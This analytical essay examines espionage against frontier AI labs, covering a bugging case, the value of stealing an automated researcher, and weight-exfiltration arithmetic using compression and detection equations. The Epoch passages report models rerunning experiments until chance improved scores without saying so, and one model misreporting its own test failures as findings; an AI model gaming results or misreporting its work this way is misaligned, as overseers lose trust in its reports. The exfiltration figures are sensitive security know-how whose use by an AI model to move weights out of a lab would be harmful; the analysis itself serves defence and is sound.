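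Later filings added a possible Saudi connection but did not change the charge. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors alleged that Alfozan had been in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official had bought the tickets on which his wife and infant son left for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors used these links to argue that he might flee. On 19 October a judge kept him in custody.

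On 24 November the same judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The defence had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the release request wrongly assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), relaying a CNBC report. Alfozan is presumed innocent unless convicted.

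If prosecutors prove that he was spying for someone, the choice of room will suggest that the spying was meant to get information a rival can't learn from a public model, such as what executives plan to do next or how far an unreleased system has advanced. For now, the case shows only that someone inside a leading lab could hide a recorder in such a room for about two days. It can't show why a rival would turn to spying, because nobody has established that a rival was involved.

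### False applicants and missing weights

Anthropic gave investors a more general warning in a filing with the American financial regulator before it listed its shares in November 2026. It wrote, "We have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted" by job applicants using false identities (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure its employees.

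The words "have been" make this more than a standard warning about what might happen. But a company selling shares has good legal reasons to disclose every plausible risk, and this one doesn't say how many applicants there were or who sent them. Some may have applied to earn a salary rather than to steal secrets. North Korea, for example, has placed thousands of technology workers in foreign companies under false names, largely to earn money for the state.

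No comparable evidence exists for the theft of a frontier model's weights. The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed public case as of December 2025, and neither of the two prosecutions in 2026 established one. Weights have leaked after companies gave them to outsiders. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone with access posted the weights online. In early 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. These leaks are therefore weak evidence about whether a spy could take a model that a lab keeps to itself.

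Companies may also keep quiet about a theft. In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI had told its staff about the breach but not the public, who learned of it from the Times report more than a year later.

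### Why incidents don't reveal the cause

The number of known cases depends on how often spies try, how often someone notices, and how often the news becomes public. Suppose spies make ten attempts a year against AI labs and the public learns of 20% of them, or two cases. If the labs get better at finding spies and the share rises to 40%, the public learns of four cases, even though the number of attempts hasn't changed.

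The labs have become more watchful. OpenAI appointed an FBI veteran to run its corporate security in August 2025 and has since hired from the CIA. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Constantin reports both moves in an account of a Financial Times investigation. OpenAI also used its own AI models to identify who had planted the recorder, which would have worked far less well a few years earlier.

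The number of cases can also rise because officials are looking harder or bringing different charges. Kao and Tadepalli describe the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022 and produced more than 70 cases by 2021. Some were for failing to disclose foreign funding, with no direct evidence that anyone had stolen technology.

Even a real increase in attempts could have several causes. While labs were growing more secretive, AI models and research also became much more valuable, and that gave everyone a stronger reason to steal them. In the formula for a thief's choice, raising the value of each month of progress has the same effect as removing an ordinary route. AI tools may also have made hacking easier. And rivals were distilling American models on a very large scale throughout this period, so the route that mattered most to them had not closed.

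Espionage might also make labs more secretive. This effect seems to be uncommon in other industries. Kao and Tadepalli found that companies' revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years of a successful theft, but the companies barely changed how they shared knowledge or whom they hired. AI labs may be different, since they treat security as part of their strategy and expect to be targets.

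*An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage* observes that export controls and cyberespionage have increased together, and that few studies examine the conditions under which states steal industrial secrets. The two could have increased together because controls provoke spying, because spying leads governments to impose controls, or because growing rivalry causes both.

### What data would tell the causes apart

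Each explanation predicts a different pattern of attempts, provided that labs record the failures as well as the successes.

| Possible cause of more cases | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Rivals have lost other routes | Attempts rise most against withheld models and among rivals that lost access, then fall when the lab releases the model |
| AI has become more valuable | Attempts rise against released and withheld models alike, including by rivals whose access hasn't changed |
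| Hacking has become cheaper | Attempts also rise in other industries with similar defences |
| Labs detect more | Labs uncover more old intrusions and find new ones sooner |
| Prosecutors are more active | Charges rise faster than reports of theft from companies |

The most useful comparison would be between two labs with equally capable models, one on sale and the other withheld. If spies concentrated on the withheld model, that would support substitution, the idea that rivals steal models because they can't distil them. But a lab may withhold a model because it is unusually good at research, and spies might target it for that reason instead. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by tracking theft attempts on the same model before and after its release. Release would let rivals distil the model without changing its abilities, so a drop in attempts would point to substitution,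 unless the spies had moved on to a newer internal model.

Researchers could run a rougher test by comparing attempted thefts from each lab before and after it restricted access. OpenAI blocked users in China from its API in July 2024, and Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control in September 2025. But these restrictions made access harder without ending it, so finding no increase in theft would be weak evidence of what would happen if a lab took its best model off the market.

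Such a study would also need far more cases than the public knows about. Kao and Tadepalli's 164 incidents average between five and six a year across the whole American economy. To compare one AI lab with another, researchers would need confidential records from the labs and the FBI showing when each attempt began, its target, its likely sponsor and whether it succeeded. Attempts that nobody noticed would still be missing. Glitz and Meyersson avoided that gap because they had East Germany's own spying records, which became available only after the state collapsed.

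## Is an automated researcher worth more to a thief than a product model?

A thief that copies a product model, one whose answers anyone can buy, gets a fixed set of abilities, much of which it could have got by distilling the model or waiting for an open model to match it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones, and says the gap has been about that size for several years. An automated researcher also has abilities that a thief can use at once, but it is valuable mainly because it speeds up work on every later model. If the lab hasn't released it, rivals can't buy or distil it.

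For Banerjee, whether an unreleased model is worth stealing depends on how much it speeds up research. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model, GPT-8, that the company uses only internally and that makes its research five times faster. A lagging country that stole GPT-8 could speed up its own research fivefold and would find it "dramatically easier" to overtake the leader. If the model didn't speed up research this way, Banerjee thinks it may be less valuable to steal.

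*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons to expect a thief to gain a lot. A thief could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without first recruiting talented researchers. The stolen system could also keep getting more capable after it left the lab, while a stolen product model would only become outdated.

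The longer a thief keeps a stolen automated researcher, the more it is worth relative to a stolen product model. Suppose the product model starts six months ahead of the best open model. As open models improve, that lead shrinks to three months after three months and disappears after six. A researcher that doubles the thief's pace of progress adds a month to the thief's lead every month, which gives it a three-month lead after three months and a six-month lead after six. The researcher is therefore worth more than the product model after the first three months.

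### A worked example

Banerjee gives the thief the same multiplier as the leader, but a thief with fewer chips would probably get less from the same system. In an illustrative case, the follower starts 12 months behind, measured in months of progress at the pace before either side had AI help. The automated researcher multiplies the leader's pace by 5 and would multiply the thief's by 2.

gap after t months = 12 + (leader's multiplier − follower's multiplier) × t

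In six months the leader makes 30 months of progress. Without the theft, the follower makes six months of progress and the gap grows from 12 months to 36. The stolen system doubles the follower's speed, so it makes 12 months of progress instead, but the gap still grows by 18 months, to 30.

| Follower's multiplier | Its progress in six months | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no theft) | 6 months | 36 months |
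| 2 | 12 months | 30 months |
| 3 | 18 months | 24 months |
| 5 | 30 months | 12 months |
| 7 | 42 months | 0 |

The gap keeps growing unless the thief's multiplier reaches 5. To catch up within six months, the thief would need a multiplier of 7, which is more than the leader gets from its own system. A thief therefore can't use the extra speed to overtake a leader that has more chips and keeps working at full pace, but it could if the leader slowed down. If diminishing returns or an agreed pause brought the leader's multiplier back to 1, a thief with a multiplier of 2 would close the original gap in a year.

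### What the example leaves out

The calculation includes only the thief's own research, but the thief also has the leader's current model from the first day. After three months the leader has advanced by 15 months, so the thief's best model, which is still the stolen one, is 15 months behind. Without the theft, the gap would be 24 months. After six months the thief's own research reaches the level of the stolen model, and after that the copy is useful only for speeding up research.

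A thief that can steal repeatedly stays closer to the leader. If it copies the leader's newest model every six months, its best model is never more than 30 months behind. After a single theft, the gap would be 48 months by the end of the first year. A newer model might also bring a higher multiplier.

The thief may get the lab's methods along with the weights. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if an American company soon trained an AI system better at research than any person, China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe the weights. If the thief got all of the leader's methods and could use them immediately, its research would start level with the leader's instead of 12 months behind.

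| What the thief takes | Gap after six months | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 months | 60 months |
| Weights only | 30 months | 48 months |
| Methods only | 24 months | 48 months |
| Both | 18 months | 36 months |

For the first year, the methods are worth more than the automated researcher's weights, because they provide 12 months of progress at once while the weights add one extra month of progress each month. With a multiplier of 3 instead of 2, the weights would match the methods after six months. A real thief would rarely get all of the methods and would need time to learn them, which favours the weights somewhat.

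The example also keeps both multipliers constant. The thief could use its faster research to build a better automated researcher and raise its multiplier, but the leader would be doing the same with more chips.

### How much AI speeds up research now

A multiplier of 5 is well above current estimates. In November 2026, after its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR said the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a multiplier nearer 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

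The public evidence for the estimate comes largely from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

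Much of the acceleration shows up in models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that internal models show more than a one-time jump in progress, whereas someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. This gives a thief a reason to prefer an internal model to one on sale.

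Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

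METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have passed the level of research automation that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Other ways of measuring the speed-up are weaker. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing its sample size, the framing of its questions, and earlier METR research which found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Counting code can also mislead. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that a lab's code output can grow much faster than its research, though this is a personal view that some colleagues dispute. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that benchmarks are becoming less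 informative and that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If the leader in the worked example had a multiplier of 2 and the thief got 1.7 from the stolen system, the theft would reduce the gap after six months by about four months, from 18 months to 13.8.

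These numbers may soon be out of date. After METR's report, all of the forecasters on Lifland's team expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as an AI system that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A forecast that changes this much after one report could change back, but a thief that needs a year to prepare would plan for the multiplier it expected by then.

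### What the thief can do with fewer chips

An automated researcher needs chips for two purposes, to run copies of itself and to run the experiments it designs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how the two combine:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and by AI. Doubling only the labour makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling the chips as well makes it twice as fast. To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast without more chips, a lab would need to make its researchers about 2.6 times as productive. Lifland and colleagues also stress that such a speedup is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

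Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR estimated. When researchers become more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the lab has good reason to give them proportionally more chips. The formula then attributes 55% of the combined gain to labour and 45% to the chips, which reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to 44%. AI alone would then have made Anthropic's progress about 1.4 times as fast. A thief with that multiplier would save about two and a half months in half a year, compared with about four months at a multiplier of 1.7.

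A weakness of this argument is its assumption that each extra chip costs the lab the same. If chips become more expensive as the lab uses more of them, it will add fewer, and AI deserves more of the credit. Tadepalli accepts that the assumption is probably false, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model.

Barlark reports that METR found no significant shortage of computing power for experiments over the next 12 months, and Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic can avoid a shortage by giving research more chips. One Anthropic researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

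This disagreement matters less for theft than it seems. Even if METR is right that Anthropic won't run short of chips, a thief who copies the system doesn't get Anthropic's chips with it. A Chinese lab that has trouble buying advanced chips could reach a limit that Anthropic avoids by spending more.

The same formula can estimate how much having fewer chips would lower the thief's multiplier. To reach a multiplier of 5 without extra chips for experiments, the leader would need about 19 times as much labour, nearly all of it from AI. A thief with as many human researchers as the leader, but chips for only a seventh as many AI workers, would have about 3.5 times its original labour, which gives a multiplier of 2, as in the worked example.

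But a thief with a seventh of the leader's chips for experiments would also have been slower to begin with. By the formula, its unaided pace would be about 40% of the leader's, so doubling that pace would gain it only two and a half months in half a year, not six. Banerjee's thief, which speeds up fivefold, would need nearly as many chips as the leader, as well as the leader's model.

Even this formula may overstate the thief's gain, because under it more labour can always make up for missing chips. If half the time in a research project goes on waiting for experiments that the AI system can't shorten, doing everything else instantly would only double the pace, however good the stolen system was. But an AI system with excellent judgement might choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, which would most help a thief with few chips.

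Clymer and colleagues describe a threshold at which AI agents could improve rapidly to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with "little compute" and help from only a few people. But they define "little" as less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training. As worded, that limit is more than any thief could hope to have, so an AI system could cross the threshold and still be of little use to a thief with few chips.

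### Cheap research and its limits

Some AI research already needs very few chips. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study published in August by Anthropic researchers and a colleague, used AI agents to look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

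The best methods improved the models' behaviour on all ten problems, including on tests the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems. On average, the agents took about six hours to beat the best human idea. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

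But the comparison favoured the agents. They could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. Even so, 150 half-hour training runs take only about 75 chip-hours, which almost any thief could obtain.

In a further test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It raised that version's score to 65%, close to the 72% the released model reached after Anthropic's full training for good behaviour. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not invent new training methods. The score covered only the ten problems in the study.

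All of this work aimed to improve a score that could be computed cheaply and automatically. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only when an AI agent works for days, because each experiment would take much longer. The research that makes a frontier model more capable often needs long training runs too, so a thief couldn't assume it would be as fast or cheap.

Epoch AI tested a harder kind of research by giving two models 3,000 chip-hours each to invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had to match the gains from a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently by adapting older methods, achieved at most 15% of those gains once the testers allowed for its slower training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran nearly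 identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither made this clear in its write-up.

Two newer models failed to match the paper's results, even though the paper was probably in their training data. Fable 5 also failed when the testers gave it the full text. A thief with a stolen method and a model of this quality would still need skilled people to make the method work.

Epoch also tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing charts. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged this work by the requirements they would apply to an employee, and in October the best models met 65% of them. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

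In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for an employee. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

These results are compatible with METR's estimate, because an AI system can make good researchers much faster without meeting their standard, as long as they choose the problems and catch its mistakes. But the results are evidence against the idea that a thief could use today's systems in place of a skilled staff. For now, the speedup depends partly on the people using the model, and a thief would have to supply its own researchers. This may change quickly, since Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

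### What a rival can buy instead

Product models and automated researchers also overlap more than the worked example suggests. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra, and according to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called it the automated research intern he had wanted. The agents in Chen's main experiments ran on Claude Opus 4.8, another product, and the researchers published their code, so a rival could repeat those experiments without stealing anything.

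A stolen system's value to a thief depends on how much faster the thief could work with it than with the best system it could buy. Suppose a follower in the worked example could get a multiplier of 1.5 from a product. After six months, it would be 33 months behind without the theft and 30 months behind with it. The theft would gain it three months, half as much as in the original example.

Buying access has drawbacks for a rival, though. The leading American labs bar users in China. A company that used a competitor's model for its own research would have to send its code and ideas to that competitor's servers, or to a reseller it might trust even less. The lab could also withdraw the model at any time. A stolen copy running on the thief's own chips avoids all three problems, so it may be worth having even if it is only slightly better than the product model.

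### When the product model is the better target

A thief with few chips has less use for an automated researcher. About 16 chips can run a large model, but they won't also support thousands of AI workers and their experiments. That many chips may be enough for a small team that wants to use the model for hacking or analysing stolen documents.

The comparison also changes for a thief who wants to carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons, because that thief may need an ability only once and may need it now. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Stealing a current product model would give a hacker that lead immediately. A stolen product model with its safeguards removed may also have no legal substitute for these uses, since most customers can't buy a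 model without safeguards. An internal model could be even more useful, but because of its greater hacking skill rather than its ability to speed up research.

The product model can also be worth more if the multiplier is small. In the earlier comparison, the thief started with a product model six months ahead of open ones, and a stolen researcher that doubled the thief's pace was worth as much after three months. A researcher with a multiplier of 1.2 would take five months to be worth as much, and by then each would be worth only one month of progress. A thief that wanted quick results would have little reason to prefer the researcher.

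### Companies

A company that already trains large models gains little by stealing a product model, because it can distil the same product at much lower risk. Stealing an unreleased automated researcher would give the company something new, and it could keep the stolen system for internal research, where customers can't test it.

The company can benefit without catching the leader, since it also competes with other followers. Suppose two companies start 12 months behind the leader and one of them steals the researcher in the worked example. After six months the thief is 30 months behind the leader but six months ahead of the other company. That lead could be worth a great deal in a market where several followers sell similar models at similar prices.

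If a smaller company has few chips and needs sales this year, a finished model would be more useful to it than an automated researcher, because faster research wouldn't produce something to sell in time. But distilling a product or adapting an open model would usually be safer than stealing one.

### States

A state with a large AI industry could hand a stolen automated researcher to a domestic lab that has the chips to use it. More people would then know about the theft, but the state could get better models for its military and economy for years. A state without such an industry can't make much use of faster AI research, so it has more to gain from a product model that it can run for its intelligence services.

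How much a state would risk to get an automated researcher depends on what it thinks happens to countries that fall behind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a common view that the first country to control AI as capable as the best people in every field could use it to dominate all the others. A state that believed this would have a very strong motive to steal. But the theft in the worked example wouldn't be enough to protect that state, because six months later it would be 30 months behind instead of 36. It would also need the methods, more chips, repeated thefts or some way to slow the leader down.

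Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race could dominate the losers so completely. If they are right, a follower can tolerate a growing gap, and it matters more how soon the follower gains particular abilities, such as finding and fixing the flaws in its own power grid. A theft helps more with that. In the example, the follower would need 12 months of its own research to reach the leader's initial level, but only six with the stolen researcher. In the meantime, it can use the stolen model itself.

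## How hard is it to steal a model today?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A lab at level 3 can probably keep out criminal syndicates but can't reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government.

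Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed the labs without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, since outsiders can't see every control a company uses and may also miss weaknesses. The rating also applies to the labs as a whole, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out, so either lab might guard its best model more closely than the rating suggests. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at level 3. Anthropic had already conceded that it could not promise to stop a capable state.

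### What Anthropic says about its own security

In its *Risk Report* (2026) of 14 August, Anthropic says it aims its protections at criminals, political hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that use new combinations of "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Anthropic conceded that no frontier developer could stop such attackers, and said it was investing heavily to become able to.

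A security commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists three reasons Anthropic expects model theft to become harder to prevent. Its models run in a growing number of data centres, and some of the companies that own them have weaker security than others. AI is improving faster than defences are. As Anthropic checks its customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

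The last reason is Anthropic's substitution argument. Anthropic has little to gain by making it, because it implies that the company's own defences against distillation increase the risk of theft. But the argument is a prediction about incentives, so it doesn't show that attempted thefts have risen.

Anthropic describes ten controls on its weights. They include a limit on how much data can leave its systems, a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, and a block on unapproved programs. Staff need physical security keys, and those with special privileges in the cloud must prove their identity again every hour. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't tell how completely it applies those six.

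Some of the protection is also outside Anthropic's direct control. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a lab's weights are no safer than the data centres it rents, since a spy at the cloud company may be able to reach the weights. The post says Anthropic is probably breaking its promise to resist corporate spies at cloud companies, but accepts that the promise is worded slightly ambiguously. Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied with a note on the post.

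A thief who got past these controls could take unreleased models as well as those on sale. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which it uses heavily for coding, agent work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the company's best released model at the time. On Anthropic's general index of ability, though, Model 2 was only about a month ahead. Mowshowitz thinks its theft would be extremely bad.

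### Why a large file is hard to steal

A thief who reaches the weights still has to get them out. Suppose the file is 2 terabytes and the lab lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the servers that hold it. Copying the file would take 200 days, even if the thief can use the whole allowance. If the lab has a 1% chance of noticing each day, the thief has only a 13% chance of finishing undetected.

Labs can set limits like this because a model's answers are small compared with the model. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, 10 gigabytes a day is enough to serve about 330,000 people.

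Brown and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this kind of theft. They assume that the attacker has already broken into a server and found the weights unencrypted, but has to send them out over the network, disguised as ordinary answers to users. Two equations then give the time needed and the chance of success:

days needed = file size ÷ (compression × data smuggled out per day)

chance of finishing undetected = (1 − daily chance of detection)^days needed

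The paper applies the equations to a 3.6-terabyte file, roughly its estimate of GPT-4's size. Under its most generous assumptions, a thief could smuggle out 0.6 gigabytes a day from a service that sends only text, so the theft would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing the file 32-fold would cut that to 188 days. If the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing from about 0.25% to 83%.

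The kind of service a lab offers affects how long a theft takes as much as compression does. If each user also receives one image a day, stealing the uncompressed file takes about 118 days instead of 6,000, because far more data leaves the servers in normal use. A lab can reduce this risk by keeping the servers that hold the language model separate from those that produce images and sound.

The weakest number in these calculations is the daily chance of detection. Brown and colleagues chose 0.1%, assuming attackers would stay quiet enough to keep it low, and they acknowledge that their equations don't account for how greater activity might raise it. The equations also leave out the difficulty of breaking in. They don't apply to an insider with physical access, who could carry out 2 terabytes on a pocket-sized drive.

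### How far compression goes

Engineers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but those models have to work immediately. A thief can accept one that works poorly until it is repaired. Brown and colleagues therefore grouped similar weights together, stored a short code for each group, and later retrained the model to recover the abilities it lost in compression.

They tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. After they compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained it on a billion tokens (about 0.01% of its original training text), it scored 54.9% on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model with random weights and the same retraining scored 25.6%, about what guessing would give, so the abilities came from the compressed file, not the retraining.

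Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, though weights usually take 16 bits each, so 1.15 bits is nearer 14-fold. With 16-fold compression, the 200-day theft takes 12.5 days. If the daily chance of detection is 1%, the thief's chance of finishing rises from 13% to 88%.

The method did less well on a larger model with 7 billion weights. Its score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at about 3 bits per weight, and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. Brown and colleagues retrained this model on only a twentieth as much text, so more retraining might have recovered some of the loss. They suggest that a model with 70 billion weights could shrink 160-fold, but for that model they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether it could still answer questions.

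These models are tiny compared with those a state would want to steal. A multiple-choice exam also doesn't show whether a model can still work for days on a research project, where small errors can build up. Repairing a frontier model would also take a lot of chips, though far fewer than training it.

Labs have also already done some of this compression themselves. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits each. Reducing them to 1.15 bits each would shrink the file about fourfold, not 16-fold. If the 2-terabyte file in the example were already as compressed as K3, copying it would take about 50 days, and the thief would have about a 60% chance of finishing undetected.

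### Three defences for the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested ways to protect the file itself. They retrained a small model to make its weights less alike and so harder to compress. This made compression only 3% to 10% less effective, which would add about a day to a 12.5-day theft.

Another defence constantly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found a way to put the pieces back into a consistent order. They recovered a working version of one layer with a few dozen steps of training, but recovering a whole model this way looked much harder. So the defence may slow a thief down but not prevent the theft.

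The preferred option was a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where the lab made each copy. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip, and the full record survived further training. The tests did not cover whether a thief who knew about the watermark could remove it.

A watermark can help the lab prove that a model is stolen and find out which data centre it came from. That raises the penalty a thief should expect, but it can't prevent the theft. The lab also has to obtain the stolen weights to check them, which it may never manage if a state uses the model in secret.

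### Secrets that fit in a few kilobytes

These limits do little to protect research secrets. Dean compared a 2-terabyte model with 1 kilobyte of text, which would take less than a hundredth of a second to send out at 10 gigabytes a day. A spy could also memorise the text or photograph it on a screen.

For the AI 2027 forecast in April 2025, Dean treated protecting weights and protecting secrets as separate problems. A lab protects its weights at a given level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing them within two months. For secrets, it has to stop the attacker from getting even 1 kilobyte of the 10 most useful kilobytes from the past month. Dean thought at the time that a fairly amateur attempt to steal secrets might succeed, for example by paying an office cleaner $5,000.

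Dean's forecast for the security of model weights has been fairly accurate so far. Dean placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in late 2024 and expected American labs to reach level 3 in 2026, mainly by limiting how much data could leave their data centres. Anthropic now lists such a limit among its controls, and the December reviews put both companies at or just below level 3. But compression makes Dean's two-month test harder to pass. If a thief compressed a 2-terabyte file 16-fold, a lab would have to cut its daily limit on outgoing data from 10 gigabytes to about 2 to keep the file safe for two months.

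Dean was more pessimistic about secrets, forecasting that labs would not tighten office and staff security enough in 2026 to stop even a $1 million operation from getting such small amounts of information. The labs have done a good deal to improve security since then, but the recorder in OpenAI's conference room suggests that one employee could still have captured valuable conversations without accessing a protected server.

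Some of the forecast drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. The respondents largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and that companies would probably need government help to reach level 5. Many also thought that reaching it would take more than six months even if the government made it a top priority. People who attend such workshops may worry about theft more than other specialists do. No such theft has been confirmed yet, but more than three years remain before 2030.

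### What labs do about insiders

Dean assumed that about 0.5% of the employees with access to a lab's best secrets were passing them to a rival, willingly or under pressure, and that the share would peak at 1% in 2026. The 0.5% figure roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. Dean expected about 2,000 employees to have such access in 2026, so a 1% share would mean about 20 spies.

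Giving fewer people access helps less than it might seem. If each person has a 1% chance of being a spy, a group of 200 has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and cutting the group to 100 only lowers that to 63%. If better vetting lowers each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance for a group of 100 falls to about 10%.

Constantin reports that OpenAI has put turnstiles and closed-off "tented spaces" in its offices and separated its private meeting rooms from those visitors can use. Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

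OpenAI and Anthropic hire from the intelligence agencies and also draw on former senior officials. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, sits on a council that advises Anthropic on national security. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors for insider threats.

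These measures make it harder to recruit someone who can both reach a secret and take it away unnoticed. But turnstiles don't stop employees who are allowed in, and Anthropic still doesn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders. The labs' announcements describe the measures they have introduced, but independent tests would be stronger evidence that those measures work.

An outsider can sometimes get an insider's access without recruiting anyone. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was not generally available at the time. They had access to that model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and they did not get the weights. But copying the compressed weights would take 12.5 days, so a thief who went unnoticed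 for two weeks could have copied them all.

### What AI does for the attacker

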